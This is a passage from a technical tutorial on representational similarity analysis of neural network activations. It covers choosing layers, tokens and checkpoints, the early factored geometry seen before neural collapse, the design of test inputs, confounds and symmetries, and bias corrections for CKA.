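In most language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the description "red circle", the activations at "red" cannot reflect the shape. The activations at "circle" can reflect both factors, but the residual stream at that position starts from the vector for "circle", so shape may dominate in the early layers. The analyst can avoid this by ending every description with the same token, such as a full stop, so that any differences at that position come from earlier tokens.

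With natural text, the activation at the last token can reflect incidental features of how the text ends. Many of the neighbours that Llama and Gemma shared at layers 10 and 20 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which may be why the two models put them close together.

Averaging over all tokens makes the result depend less on one position, but it changes how much each factor contributes to the distances. Suppose the activations at "red" are a colour vector $c$, and those at "circle" are $c + s$, where $s$ is an orthogonal shape vector and both factors are equally strong. The average of the two is $c + \tfrac{1}{2}s$, so a change of colour adds four times as much squared distance as a change of shape.

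| Activations used | Colour and shape, equal weights | Colour alone |
|---|---|---|
| last token | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| average of both tokens | 0.85 | 0.98 |

After averaging over tokens, the colour-only prediction scores higher than the correct one. If colour appears at only one position, averaging also divides its contribution by the number of tokens, which can separate the representations of two red drawings just because one description is longer.

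The text surrounding a word also affects the score. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models' activations for 5,000 nouns with the models' own word choices. In each trial, a model saw a noun and up to 16 candidate words and chose the two most closely related to it. Two nouns counted as similar if the model made similar choices for them. The study shows how a score depends on layer and context, but it cannot test whether a network has recovered its generator, because the reference structure comes from the network's behaviour rather than from a known generative process.

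Schiekiera and colleagues always read the activations at the noun, but they varied the text around it. When they used a single prompt that focused on the word, such as a question about its meaning, the score peaked about 30% of the way through the network. When they averaged the noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, the peak moved to about 72%. Scores in the early and middle layers averaged 0.47 with the focused prompts and 0.31 with the sentences. They suggest that averaging mixes a word's different senses and topics. An analyst who looked only at the layer at 30% depth would have reached quite different conclusions from the two methods.

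### Four ways to handle the layers

**Fixing one layer in advance** is the simplest approach, and it prevents researchers from picking the layer with the best result. The choice needs a reason, for example that the network computes its output directly from the last layer. The disadvantage is that the generative factors may be much clearer in another layer.

**Reporting the full profile** means giving the score at every layer for both the main hypothesis and its rivals. The rivals matter because different predictions can peak at different layers. In the word study, the profiles for different reference matrices had an average correlation of 0.85 when the researchers used focused prompts, but only 0.37 when they averaged over sentences.

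Profiles from networks of different depths should be compared by relative depth rather than layer number. Schiekiera and colleagues also averaged their profiles by layer number, and with the sentence method the average peaked at layer 42. Only one of the eight models has 42 layers, so that peak comes from a single model.

**Concatenating the layers** joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, as Shai and colleagues did for the RRXOR process. The squared distances then add:

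$$D^{\text{all}}_{ij} = \sum_l D^{(l)}_{ij}$$

Layers with large activations dominate this sum. For example, if one layer contains only shape and another, with activations three times as large, contains only colour, the combined score is 0.80. Dividing each layer's squared distances by their mean before adding raises it to 0.97. Both scores describe the network as a whole. The combined vector has a factored geometry here even though no single layer contains both factors.

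Researchers often **select the best layer**, but reporting its score without correction exaggerates the result. Suppose a network represents neither factor, and each layer arranges the eight coloured shapes at random in a space with many dimensions. Scores against the mismatch count then vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest will average well above 0.

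| Places searched | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| one layer | 0 |
| 12 layers | 0.24 |
| 32 layers | 0.31 |
| 80 layers | 0.36 |
| 32 layers, 2 token positions, 3 reading points per layer | 0.41 |

In a real network, the layers' scores are correlated because each layer adds to the same residual stream. If each pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected maximum is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, searching 32 layers would give an expected maximum of 0.10 instead of 0.31. The remaining bias favours deeper networks because they have more layers to choose from.

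To avoid this bias, the analyst can choose the layer on one set of inputs and calculate the score on another. The second set should contain new conditions, such as green and yellow pentagons and hexagons. New drawings of the same eight coloured shapes would not remove the bias in this example, because a layer that happened to put the red circle near the red square would do so again. The analyst could also choose the layer in one training run and test it in another that started from different random weights. The chosen layer may not be the best one, but the search no longer inflates its held-out score.

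### Why training might erase the factors

The geometry of a single layer can also change completely during training. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied this with RSA on a language of two colours and four shapes, motivated by a conflict between a theory of classifiers and the observed behaviour of language models.

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described what happens when a classifier keeps training until its loss on the training data is close to zero. In the last layer, all inputs with the same label converge on one point, and the points for different labels become equally far apart. They called this neural collapse. It applies when every input has one correct label and every label has the same number of inputs. In a collapsed image classifier, pictures of cars are as far from pictures of trucks as they are from pictures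 of dogs. With $K$ labels and vectors of length 1, the inner products are

$$G_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ have the same label}\\[2pt] -\dfrac{1}{K-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For eight labels, the second value is −1/7. Replacing −1/7 with 0 doesn't change the correlation, so this prediction is equivalent to the label matrix. If every combination of colour and shape has its own label, the prediction is also the extreme joint geometry.

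The usual theoretical explanation assumes that training can set each input's activation vector freely, so it leaves out any similarity between the inputs themselves. This seems to conflict with the fact that language models' activations clearly reflect similarities in meaning. A long passage almost never appears twice in the training data, so each context usually has only one correct next token, and different contexts rarely share a continuation that could pull their activations together.

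### Coloured shapes over 10,000 epochs

Each input in the main experiment has three tokens: a unique identification number, a variety of colour and a variety of shape. For example, the correct label for "768 Dark_Red Small_Circle" is "Red_Circle". Every colour and shape has three varieties, so no input token simply means red. There are 800 inputs, 100 for each of the eight labels.

The network learns from the labels that dark red and light red belong together, because both lead to the same answers. But a red circle and a red square just have two different labels, which carry no information about what the two have in common, so any similarity between them has to come from the inputs and the way the network learns.

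Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers and widths from 4 to 64 units. Training lasted 10,000 epochs, each a full pass through the same 800 inputs. At each epoch, they computed the Gram matrix of the last-layer activations for all inputs and correlated it with the shared-factor matrix and the label matrix.

Agreement with the shared factors rose early and came close to 1 in some networks, then fell. Agreement with the label matrix grew throughout training. In the largest network, the Gram matrix clearly showed the graded pattern of two, one or no shared factors by epoch 30, 0.3% of the way through training. By epoch 10,000 it had moved towards the label pattern.

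The fall is easy to underestimate because the shared-factor matrix and the label matrix have a correlation of 0.71 over all pairs of the 800 inputs. A fully collapsed network would therefore still have a correlation of 0.71 with the shared-factor matrix, even though it placed a red circle no closer to a red square than to a blue star. Zhao and colleagues recalculated the agreement without same-label pairs and found the same rise and fall, so clustering by label does not explain the early peak.

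A shortage of dimensions does not explain the factored geometry either. Eight equally distant points need seven dimensions, so networks with a width of 4 or 6 cannot collapse completely the way wider ones can. If the factored geometry were only a way to fit the points into too few dimensions, it should be strongest in the narrow networks, but the largest networks showed both the early agreement with the factors and the later collapse most strongly.

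The researchers also tracked how tightly inputs clustered around the average for their label, and how close those averages were to being equally spaced. Both measures moved broadly toward collapse. A similar measure of clustering by colour or shape was less useful for comparing widths, because a narrow network squeezes all its activations into a small space. This is one reason they relied mainly on RSA.

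### Two more language-like tests

The other two languages have more of the structure of real sentences.

| Language | Inputs | Labels | Predicted similarity | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colours and shapes | 800 | 8 | number of shared factors | 1–8 | 4–64 |
| subjects and verbs | 10,000 | 100 | number of shared categories | 2–6 | 32–256 |
| trees | 2,000 | 16 | 1 if the relevant category matches, otherwise 0 | 4–8 | 8–256 |

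In the language of subjects and verbs, the network predicts the object of a simple sentence. The subject and verb each belong to one of ten categories, which together determine the object's category. The verb categories follow a Zipfian distribution, so a few are very common and most are rare, as with words in real text. The labels are no longer balanced, which makes equal spacing the wrong prediction for the end of training, so the researchers used a generalisation called SELI. It starts from the centred table of correct labels, $Y_c$. If the singular value decomposition of this table is $Y_c = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the predicted Gram matrix is $V\Sigma V^{\top}$.

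Agreement with the shared categories again rose early and then fell, and width had more effect than depth. Some similarity between inputs with different labels remained at the end. Zhao and colleagues think this is probably due to the uneven distribution, but leave the question for later work.

In the language of trees, brackets mark how the tokens group together. The last token has to match the category of the closest earlier token that c-commands it (a grammatical relation). That token's position varies, so the network has to use the brackets to find it. Agreement with the relevant category peaked later than in the other languages, and traces of the category structure were still visible at epoch 10,000.

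Narrow networks, with widths of 8 and 16, kept more of this structure than wider ones. Having too few dimensions may be part of the reason, since sixteen equally distant points need 15 dimensions and a network of width 8 therefore cannot collapse completely. But this cannot fully explain the result, because a network of width 16 has enough dimensions. The researchers suggest that the tree structure is harder to learn and may favour simpler arrangements.

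### Different layers at the same checkpoint

The main results cover only the last layer. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues repeat the analysis at every layer, using two measures. The first is the correlation with the label matrix. The second is the average inner product for pairs of inputs that share a factor but not a label, minus the average for pairs that share neither.

Label geometry was generally strongest near the output. With the coloured shapes, the gap due to shared factors could remain in early and middle layers after the last layer had moved towards the labels. An analyst examining only the last layer at the end of training might wrongly conclude that the network had lost the factors. In the other two languages, the upper layers often had both a large gap and strong label geometry, so the factors were not confined to early layers.

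The gap is not ideal for comparing layers, because it depends on the size of the activations. If two layers have the same geometry but one has activations twice as large, its gap is four times as large. A correlation restricted to pairs with different labels would avoid this problem.

### A simplified model of the two phases

To find out why the factors appear first, the researchers analysed a much simpler network called a spherical bag-of-words model. It gives every token a vector, adds the vectors for an input, and rescales the sum to length 1. It ignores the order of the tokens and has no attention. If $x_i$ lists the tokens in input $i$, $H$ contains the token vectors, and $W$ contains one direction per label, training minimises

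$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log\, \text{softmax}_{y_i}\!\left(W\,\frac{Hx_i}{\lVert Hx_i \rVert}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label, and softmax turns the label scores into probabilities. The mathematical analysis uses fixed, equally spaced label directions $W$ and replaces the varieties with one token for each colour and shape.

Their first theorem covers a single step of gradient descent. It assumes that the network starts with nearly equal probabilities for all labels, that the activation vectors have nearly equal lengths, and that they are only weakly aligned with the correct label directions. The departures from these conditions have to be small compared with $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.35 for eight labels. If there are $m$ inputs per label, the change in the activations is then approximately

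$$\Delta Z \approx \alpha\eta\, W(I + mS)$$

where $S$ is the $8 \times 8$ shared-factor matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the initial length of the activation vectors.

The shared-factor matrix appears because inputs that share a token also share that token's vector. Training on a red square changes the vector for red, which moves every other red input. With 100 inputs per label, a red circle moves 201 units towards its own label direction, 100 units towards each of the directions for red square, red triangle, red star and blue circle, and none towards those for blue square, blue triangle and blue star.

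This does not reproduce the shared-factor matrix exactly. If the change is large compared with the starting activations, the new Gram matrix is proportional to $(I + mS)W(I + mS)$. Changing the colour then adds twice as much squared distance as changing the shape, because each colour appears in half of the inputs and each shape in a quarter. The correlation with the shared-factor matrix over the 800 inputs would be 0.95.

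The second theorem describes the end of training. It assumes that gradient descent reaches a global minimum of the loss, which the researchers do not prove. At such a minimum, every input's representation points in the direction of its label, so the geometry has collapsed. This is possible because each input has an identification number, a token that no other input contains, and the model can adjust that token's vector to put the input's representation anywhere. The collapse also requires the rescaling to length 1. Without it, according to the researchers, the model keeps its factored structure even at convergence.

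The theorems describe only the first step and the final state, so simulations are needed to find when the peak occurs and how high it is. With 40 inputs, the model went through both phases whether the label directions were fixed or learned, although learning them delayed the change. The same happened with all 800 inputs and the original varieties of colour and shape. The two phases therefore don't require attention or many layers. However, the model adds a colour vector to a shape vector, so it has a factored structure built in, and its early phase is less surprising than the transformers'. It also could not learn the language of trees, where token order matters.

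### From small languages to large models

Zhao and colleagues point out two main differences between their experiments and ordinary language-model training. Their networks saw the same inputs thousands of times, whereas a language model mostly sees new text, so it is unclear whether a language model would ever reach the collapsed phase. Their networks also made one prediction per input, while a language model makes one at every position. The first few words of a text do recur with different continuations, and these short contexts might help establish similarities in meaning. The experiments also do not show whether the early geometry helps a network generalise.

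In larger models, some kinds of agreement can peak early under ordinary training. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* follows the vocabulary vectors across 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. These vectors are the input to the first layer, so they do not depend on context. In Pythia, agreement with people's ratings of word similarity came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Agreement with parts of speech, dictionary tags and verb classes peaked at around 15% of training, then settled at a lower level.

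The timing depended on the hypothesis and the model. In OLMo, agreement with parts of speech kept rising. In Pythia, agreement with a prediction that combined parts of speech and dictionary tags rose more steadily than agreement with either alone, and was the highest among the syntactic predictions. Agreement with differences in word-frequency rank grew gradually throughout training. The best checkpoint for one model RDM can therefore be too early for another.

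The vectors can keep changing after the score has stabilised. Between step 20,000 and the end of training, the largest changes brought rare technical words closer to their other forms, for example "neutrino" to "neutrinos". To detect such changes without a hypothesis, the researchers correlated the RDM at each checkpoint with the RDM at the end of training. The 100 most common words settled fastest, while many rarer words kept some of their arrangement from the random starting weights.

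The early peak in Pythia resembles the one for the coloured shapes, but it is not evidence of neural collapse, which concerns the last layer and the labels. The Pythia peak was measured in vocabulary vectors, against reference structures that come from human ratings and annotations rather than a known generative process. If agreement with parts of speech falls, the network may have moved to a more detailed structure that the annotations leave out. With a synthetic language, the analyst can write down the competing structure and test it directly.

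### What to report

A report should give the layer's number and the total number of layers, and say whether the activations come from the residual stream or a component's output, and whether they come before or after any normalisation. It should also give the exact token or the averaging method, along with the surrounding text. For the checkpoint, it should give the number of training steps and passes through the data, and the network's accuracy at that point. Accuracy matters because a high RSA score early in training may come from a network that cannot yet do the task.

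The report should also explain how the analyst made each choice and how many alternatives they examined. For the coloured shapes, this description would be enough: "We used the residual stream after layer 8 of 8, before the final normalisation, at the last input token, after 30 of 10,000 epochs. We fixed the layer and position before training, and chose the checkpoint from 20 candidates in a separate training run. The appendix gives scores for all layers and checkpoints."

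## Choosing the inputs

An RSA score describes a network on a particular set of inputs, so changing the inputs can change the score even if the network's geometry stays the same. The two stretched networks from the first section are an example. In one, changing the colour adds nine times as much squared distance as changing the shape, and in the other it is the reverse. The author calculated their Pearson scores against the mismatch count for two, four and ten shapes, with all the shapes equally far apart.

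| Inputs | Colour stretched | Shape stretched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 colours × 2 shapes | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 colours × 4 shapes | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 2 colours × 10 shapes | 0.92 | 0.46 |

With ten shapes, 180 of the 190 pairs differ in shape, so the shape part of the prediction hardly varies. Most of the variation comes from colour, which favours the network dominated by colour. Two analysts could therefore test the same network on different numbers of shapes and correctly report 0.59 and 0.92.

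### How many conditions

The chance variation in a random network's score shrinks quickly as the number of conditions grows. It was 0.15 for the eight coloured shapes in the previous section. The figures below are the author's estimates.

| Design | Conditions | Pairs | Pairs sharing neither factor | Standard deviation of a random network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 6 | 33% | 0.38 |
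| 2 × 4 | 8 | 28 | 43% | 0.15 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 120 | 60% | 0.07 |
| 5 × 10 | 50 | 1,225 | 73% | 0.02 |

A score of 0.4 is weak evidence with four conditions but would be very unlikely to arise by chance with fifty. Adding values to each factor creates more conditions, but it also makes pairs that share a value on one factor rarer, and the analyst needs those pairs to tell the factors apart. Four or five values per factor is a reasonable compromise when there are only two factors.

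### How many inputs per condition

If each condition has only one input, the analyst cannot tell whether a response is due to the condition or to that particular input. A unit that responds to a drawing of a red circle might respond to red circles in general, or only to that drawing because the circle is in the top left corner.

Repeating a few inputs many times can make a classifier's accuracy misleading. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined brain recordings from ten people who had each seen 72 pictures, in six categories, 72 times. They found 19 papers that used these recordings, 18 of which appeared to train and test classifiers on responses to the same pictures. A classifier could then succeed by recognising individual pictures instead of categories. Kilgallen and colleagues estimate that this inflated the reported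 accuracies by between 4.46% and 7.42%. The same procedure could even "decode" arbitrary categories that they had made up.

These results concern decoding, but the lesson applies to RSA. Running the same drawing through a deterministic network twice adds no information, and running near-copies adds little. Fifty sentences about red circles, all built from one template, provide far less information than fifty varied sentences.

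### Pairs with the same label

If each condition has several inputs and its own output label, two inputs from the same condition share a label, and any network that can do the task is likely to place them close together. These pairs also have the highest value in the shared-factor matrix, so they raise the score whether or not the network represents colour and shape separately.

The previous section gave a score of 0.71 for a completely collapsed network, which keeps only the label, with 100 inputs for each of the eight labels. This score is the correlation between the label matrix and the shared-factor matrix over all pairs of inputs. The author's calculation below shows where the figure comes from and how it changes with fewer inputs.

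| The pair shares | Shared-factor entry | Label entry | Pairs, 5 inputs per label | Pairs, 100 inputs per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both factors (same label) | 2 | 1 | 80 | 39,600 |
| one factor | 1 | 0 | 400 | 160,000 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 300 | 120,000 |
| **Correlation** | | | **0.68** | **0.71** |

With five inputs per label, there are 780 pairs. The products of the deviations from the two means sum to 102.6, and the squared deviations sum to 317.9 for the shared-factor matrix and 71.8 for the label matrix, so

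$$r = \frac{102.6}{\sqrt{317.9 \times 71.8}} = 0.68$$

A network without factors has a correlation of 0.60 with two inputs per label, and the correlation approaches $5/7$, or 0.714, as the number of inputs grows. An analyst who expects such a network to score zero would misread these results.

The remedy is to correlate only over pairs with different labels, as Zhao and colleagues did in their training study. For the collapsed network, this correlation is undefined because all the remaining distances are equal. But real networks rarely collapse perfectly, and the correlation doesn't depend on how large the differences are. If the squared distance were 1.00 for pairs that share neither factor and 0.99 for pairs that share one, the correlation would be 1.00.

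The analyst should therefore also report the gap between pairs that share a factor and pairs that share none. It is best to calculate this separately for each factor:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{colour}} = \frac{\bar D_{\text{share neither}} - \bar D_{\text{share colour only}}}{\bar D_{\text{different labels}}}$$

Dividing by the average distance between inputs with different labels makes networks comparable even when their activations differ in size. In the crossed design, the numerator equals the raw regression weight for colour from the earlier section on choosing factors.

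| Network (100 inputs per label) | Score, all pairs | Score, different labels | Colour gap | Shape gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour and shape, equal strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| colour stretched | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| colour only | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| label only | 0.71 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| label, with a 1% trace of the factors | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last networks have the same score over different-label pairs, but their gaps differ by a factor of 70. The gaps also distinguish the network that represents shape weakly from the one that does not represent it, although the two networks' scores are close.

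### Uneven and correlated factors

A factor's share of the score depends on how often each of its values occurs. Suppose the analyst keeps many separate drawings per condition, and both networks' activations depend only on colour and shape. If half the drawings are red, the colour-stretched network scores 0.82 and the shape-stretched network scores 0.75. If 90% are red, most pairs share a colour, so the colour part of the prediction varies less. The scores become 0.75 and 0.81, so the shape-stretched network now scores higher. In both samples, a regression with one weight per factor recovers the true weights of 9 and 1.

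Values rarely occur equally often in natural data, and a network may represent the rare ones less well because it saw fewer examples of them in training. To test for this, the analyst should still use equal numbers of red and blue drawings. Otherwise, the analyst could not separate the effect of unequal numbers on the score from the effect of training frequency on the network.

Correlations between factors are harder to deal with. Take two colours and two shapes, each equally common, and let $\phi$ be the correlation between colour and shape across the inputs. In a large sample, the colour and shape RDMs then have a correlation of $\phi^2$, and a network that represents only colour has a score against the mismatch count of

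$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+\phi^2}{2}}$$

This is 0.71 when the factors are independent and 0.91 when $\phi = 0.8$. Weak correlations between the factors do little harm because the correlation between the RDMs is $\phi^2$, which is only 0.09 when $\phi = 0.3$.

If two factors always vary together, no analysis can separate them. Suppose a sample contains only red circles, red squares, blue triangles and blue stars. Two pairs of conditions share a colour and the other four share neither colour nor shape, so a network that represents only colour gets a perfect score against the two-factor prediction. Regression does not help, because no two conditions share a shape, which makes the shape RDM constant and its effect indistinguishable from the intercept. The analyst needs other inputs, such as blue circles.

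### Features that imitate a factor

A nuisance feature is anything that varies across the inputs but is not part of the hypothesis, such as position, brightness or sentence length. If red drawings tend to be larger than blue ones, size can be mistaken for colour, just as one factor can be mistaken for another. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, studied what they call second-order confounds, features whose distances follow the same pattern as another feature's. For example, if objects with similar surfaces also have similar shapes, a system that responds to surfaces and one that responds to shapes will have similar RDMs.

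In their first study, Dujmović and colleagues simulated 100 points in a plane, divided into two clusters. One system measured similarity by the straight-line distance between points, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the clusters were centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), the two similarity matrices were highly correlated, because points that were far apart also lay in different directions. When the clusters were centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), which lie in the same direction, the correlation was low, although neither system had changed. The researchers call the high correlation between different systems a mimic effect and its dependence on the dataset a modulation effect.

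In the second study, the researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and measured the distances between categories in its last convolutional layer. They then added one pixel to every photograph, in a position that depended on the category. In one version, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at more than 0.90 with the distances between categories in the first network. In two other versions, this correlation was near zero or negative. They used ten sets of positions for each version and trained new classifiers on the altered photographs.

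The new networks classified the altered photographs perfectly but performed near chance without the pixel, so they had learned to rely on it. Yet when the pixel positions matched the first network's geometry, the RSA score between the new network and the first was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower for the other two versions, and it was low for all three when the test photographs lacked the pixel.

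One objection is that the researchers designed the pixel positions to match the target. They also calculated the scores from the five photographs per category whose activations were closest to the category's average, which probably made the pattern clearer. The third study avoided this selection by using 3,200 images in eight categories. Its target was recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. Networks that relied on a small patch matched the monkeys' RDM as well as a network trained on ordinary images did, although the patch positions still came from the monkeys' data.

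In the fourth study, the researchers removed this dependence on the target by placing the pixels by hand, without using the brain data to choose the positions. They used 910 images in six categories: human and animal faces, human and animal bodies, and natural and artificial objects. They kept animate categories close together and faces closer to each other than to bodies. On 92 test images, networks with these hand-placed pixels matched the RDM of human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network, while networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Many features of real photographs probably follow the same hierarchy, since cats resemble dogs in colour and texture as well as shape.

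As Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, the results show that such confounds are plausible, but not that they explain any published finding. Two systems may also have the same geometry on one set of inputs and different geometries on another. This modulation effect is a problem for anyone who defends RSA by arguing that a representation consists of its relations, and so two systems with the same geometry represent the inputs alike by definition.

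The argument applies mainly to comparisons between two complex systems. Dujmović and colleagues consider RSA useful when the model RDM comes from an explicit hypothesis, as it does when the generative factors are known. The network's RDM can still be confounded, but the analyst controls the generating program and can rerun the test without the suspect feature. If the score dropped sharply, as it did when the researchers removed the pixel, that would show the match depended on the feature.

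### Inputs with a symmetry

A confound can give the wrong network a high score. Symmetry can cause the opposite problem, in which networks that do the same job have different similarity matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth illustrate this with a four-unit network whose inputs are directions on a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90° apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

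The four preferred directions can be at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, or all shifted by the same angle $\varphi$. This makes no difference to what the network can do, because a linear readout can recover the input exactly for any shift. But for test inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the inner product between neighbours is

$$\rho = \sin\varphi\cos\varphi$$

Without a shift, the dot product between the activations for neighbouring inputs is 0, so all four inputs are equally far apart and the network appears to treat them as unrelated. With a shift of 45°, the dot product is 0.5, so the squared distance is 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposites, as it might be on a circle. The linear CKA between these two versions of the same network is only 0.82.

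Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove two general results. The first concerns tasks that respect the symmetry. Applying the symmetry to the representation, and adjusting the readout to match, leaves performance exactly the same. The second concerns the similarity matrix over all possible inputs. It stays the same under a symmetry $g$ only if the change amounts to a rotation or reflection of the activation space:

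$$h(g^{-1}x) = O(g)\,h(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, and $O(g)$ is an orthogonal matrix that does not depend on $x$. The condition is sufficient because orthogonal matrices preserve inner products, and necessary because any two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix are related by an orthogonal matrix. An ordinary nonlinear network need not satisfy it.

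In the circle example, more units reduce the problem. The cosine similarity between neighbours can vary by 0.5 with four units but by only 0.10 with eight. However, narrower tuning increases the variation again, and training can reduce the effective number of units. In one experiment, stochastic gradient descent aligned 15 units along four directions. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

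The researchers also trained 1,000 small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity between two images 25° apart correlated with how far the units' preferred angles happened to be shifted ($r = 0.76$), but the reconstruction error did not ($r = 0.03$). CKA between networks also fell as the difference between their shifts grew ($r = -0.91$). The similarity matrices of three pretrained vision models changed with rotation as well, but object recognition may not be symmetric under rotation, so this shows only that the effect can occur in such models.

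An existing method that uses regression to remove the influence of input similarities does not solve the problem. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call for measures that ignore the symmetry, which generally requires knowledge of the space of inputs. Researchers seldom have this knowledge for natural images, but an analyst who wrote the generating program does.

When the process is known, one suggestion is to choose test inputs that the symmetry maps onto each other and a model RDM that the symmetry leaves unchanged. The full set of eight coloured shapes, with mismatch counts as the model RDM, meets both requirements. Swapping red with blue or permuting the shapes only rearranges the rows and columns of the activation RDM and leaves the mismatch counts unchanged, so the score stays the same. This would not hold if the analyst tested only red circles, red squares and blue triangles.

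For a continuous symmetry such as rotation, the analyst can average the similarities over many rotated copies of the test set. In the four-unit network, the average inner product between neighbours is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, for every shift. But averaging discards the difference between the shifted versions, so it is the wrong choice for studying that difference.

### When units outnumber inputs

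Some similarity measures are high for unrelated systems if there are few inputs and many units. With eight inputs and a layer of 512 units, random activation vectors are nearly orthogonal and have nearly the same length. Every such layer therefore has almost the same Gram matrix, with large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. Linear CKA includes the diagonal, so it treats two unrelated layers as nearly identical. For independent random activations with $n$ inputs and layers of $d_1$ and $d_2$ units, it is approximately

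$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/d_1)(1+n/d_2)}}$$

For two layers of 512 units, this gives a CKA of 0.98 with 8 inputs, 0.39 with 800 and 0.05 with 10,000. The problem is smaller but still serious when one matrix is a prediction. The author estimates that the CKA between a random layer of 512 units and the shared-factor matrix is 0.71 with 8 inputs, 0.20 with 80 and 0.04 with 800.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) found the same bias in comparisons between brains and networks. The study compared fMRI recordings of three people looking at 720 images with the layers of two image classifiers. Shuffling the images in the brain data, which destroys any real correspondence, hardly lowered ordinary CKA. A debiased version dropped to about zero for shuffled and random data but stayed slightly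 positive for the matched fMRI data. The debiased version also recovered the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers.

The debiased version sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and adjusts the centring. For entries $a_{ij}$ off the diagonal,

$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{\sum_k a_{ik}}{n-2} - \frac{\sum_k a_{kj}}{n-2} + \frac{\sum_{k,l} a_{kl}}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

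Debiased CKA is the cosine similarity between two such matrices, and it can be negative. For the stretched networks and the eight coloured shapes, it gives 0.80 and 0.49, the same as the Pearson scores. They match because every condition has the same average similarity to the others, so the correction just subtracts the overall mean. The correction removes the component that represents equal distances, so debiased CKA cannot test for the extreme joint geometry when there is one input per condition, although ordinary CKA can.

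Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, explain what this correction does and does not fix. The bias comes from terms in which the same input appears twice, and the debiased estimator removes them. It returns zero for random data because it corrects for having few inputs. Murphy and colleagues had taken this result to mean that it also corrects for the number of units. It does not. If researchers record only some of a system's units, debiased CKA is too low on average whenever the true similarity is above zero. It is multiplied by roughly

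$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_1-1}{Q_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_2-1}{Q_2}\right)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of recorded units and $\gamma$ is the effective number of dimensions, which counts directions in proportion to their variance. Two perfectly aligned systems, each with 200 recorded units and 300 effective dimensions, would score 0.40. Chun and colleagues developed an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. They tested it on two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain area of the same monkey, where the true similarity should be 1. The new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the older ones fell well short. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, also found that recording too few neurons makes CKA too low, and proposed a different correction.

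An analyst can usually record every unit of an artificial network, so this second bias arises only if they keep a subset to save memory. Keeping 50 units would reduce the debiased CKA between the equal-strength network and the shared-factor matrix by about 2%, because the network has only 3.6 effective dimensions. For a network with 100 effective dimensions, the reduction would be about 42%.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects scores from any similarity measure by shuffling the inputs of one system many times, taking a high percentile of the resulting scores as the new zero, and rescaling the rest so that a perfect score is still 1. If this threshold were 0.75, a CKA of 0.86 would become 0.44. When the study applied the correction to test the claim that networks become more alike as they grow, the trend largely disappeared for CKA and similar measures, but significant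 agreement remained in which inputs were nearest neighbours. An analyst who has picked the best layer has to repeat that selection for every shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this by applying each shuffle to all layers at once.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that measures built on all pairwise distances, including RSA, also give scores that are too high in wide networks. This does not apply on average to a Pearson correlation computed over the entries above the diagonal, because its mean over every possible shuffle of the conditions is exactly zero, whatever the width. A single score can still be high by chance when there are few conditions.

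### A sampling procedure

The test set should cross the factors, with the same number of inputs for every combination of values. If some combinations are impossible, the analyst should calculate the correlations between the model RDMs on the remaining inputs before running the network.

**Nuisance features should vary independently of the factors.** For the coloured shapes, the program should draw position, size and line thickness from the same distributions in all eight conditions. For text, every template should occur in every condition. Small samples can still contain accidental correlations, so the analyst should build an RDM for each measurable nuisance feature and check that it is nearly unrelated to the factor RDMs.

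The analysis should be repeated on fresh samples, such as ten independent sets of drawings. The spread of the ten scores shows how much the result depends on the particular drawings. Bootstrap intervals, explained in the next section, estimate this variation from a single sample. At least one set should include new colours and shapes, to test whether the result extends to them.

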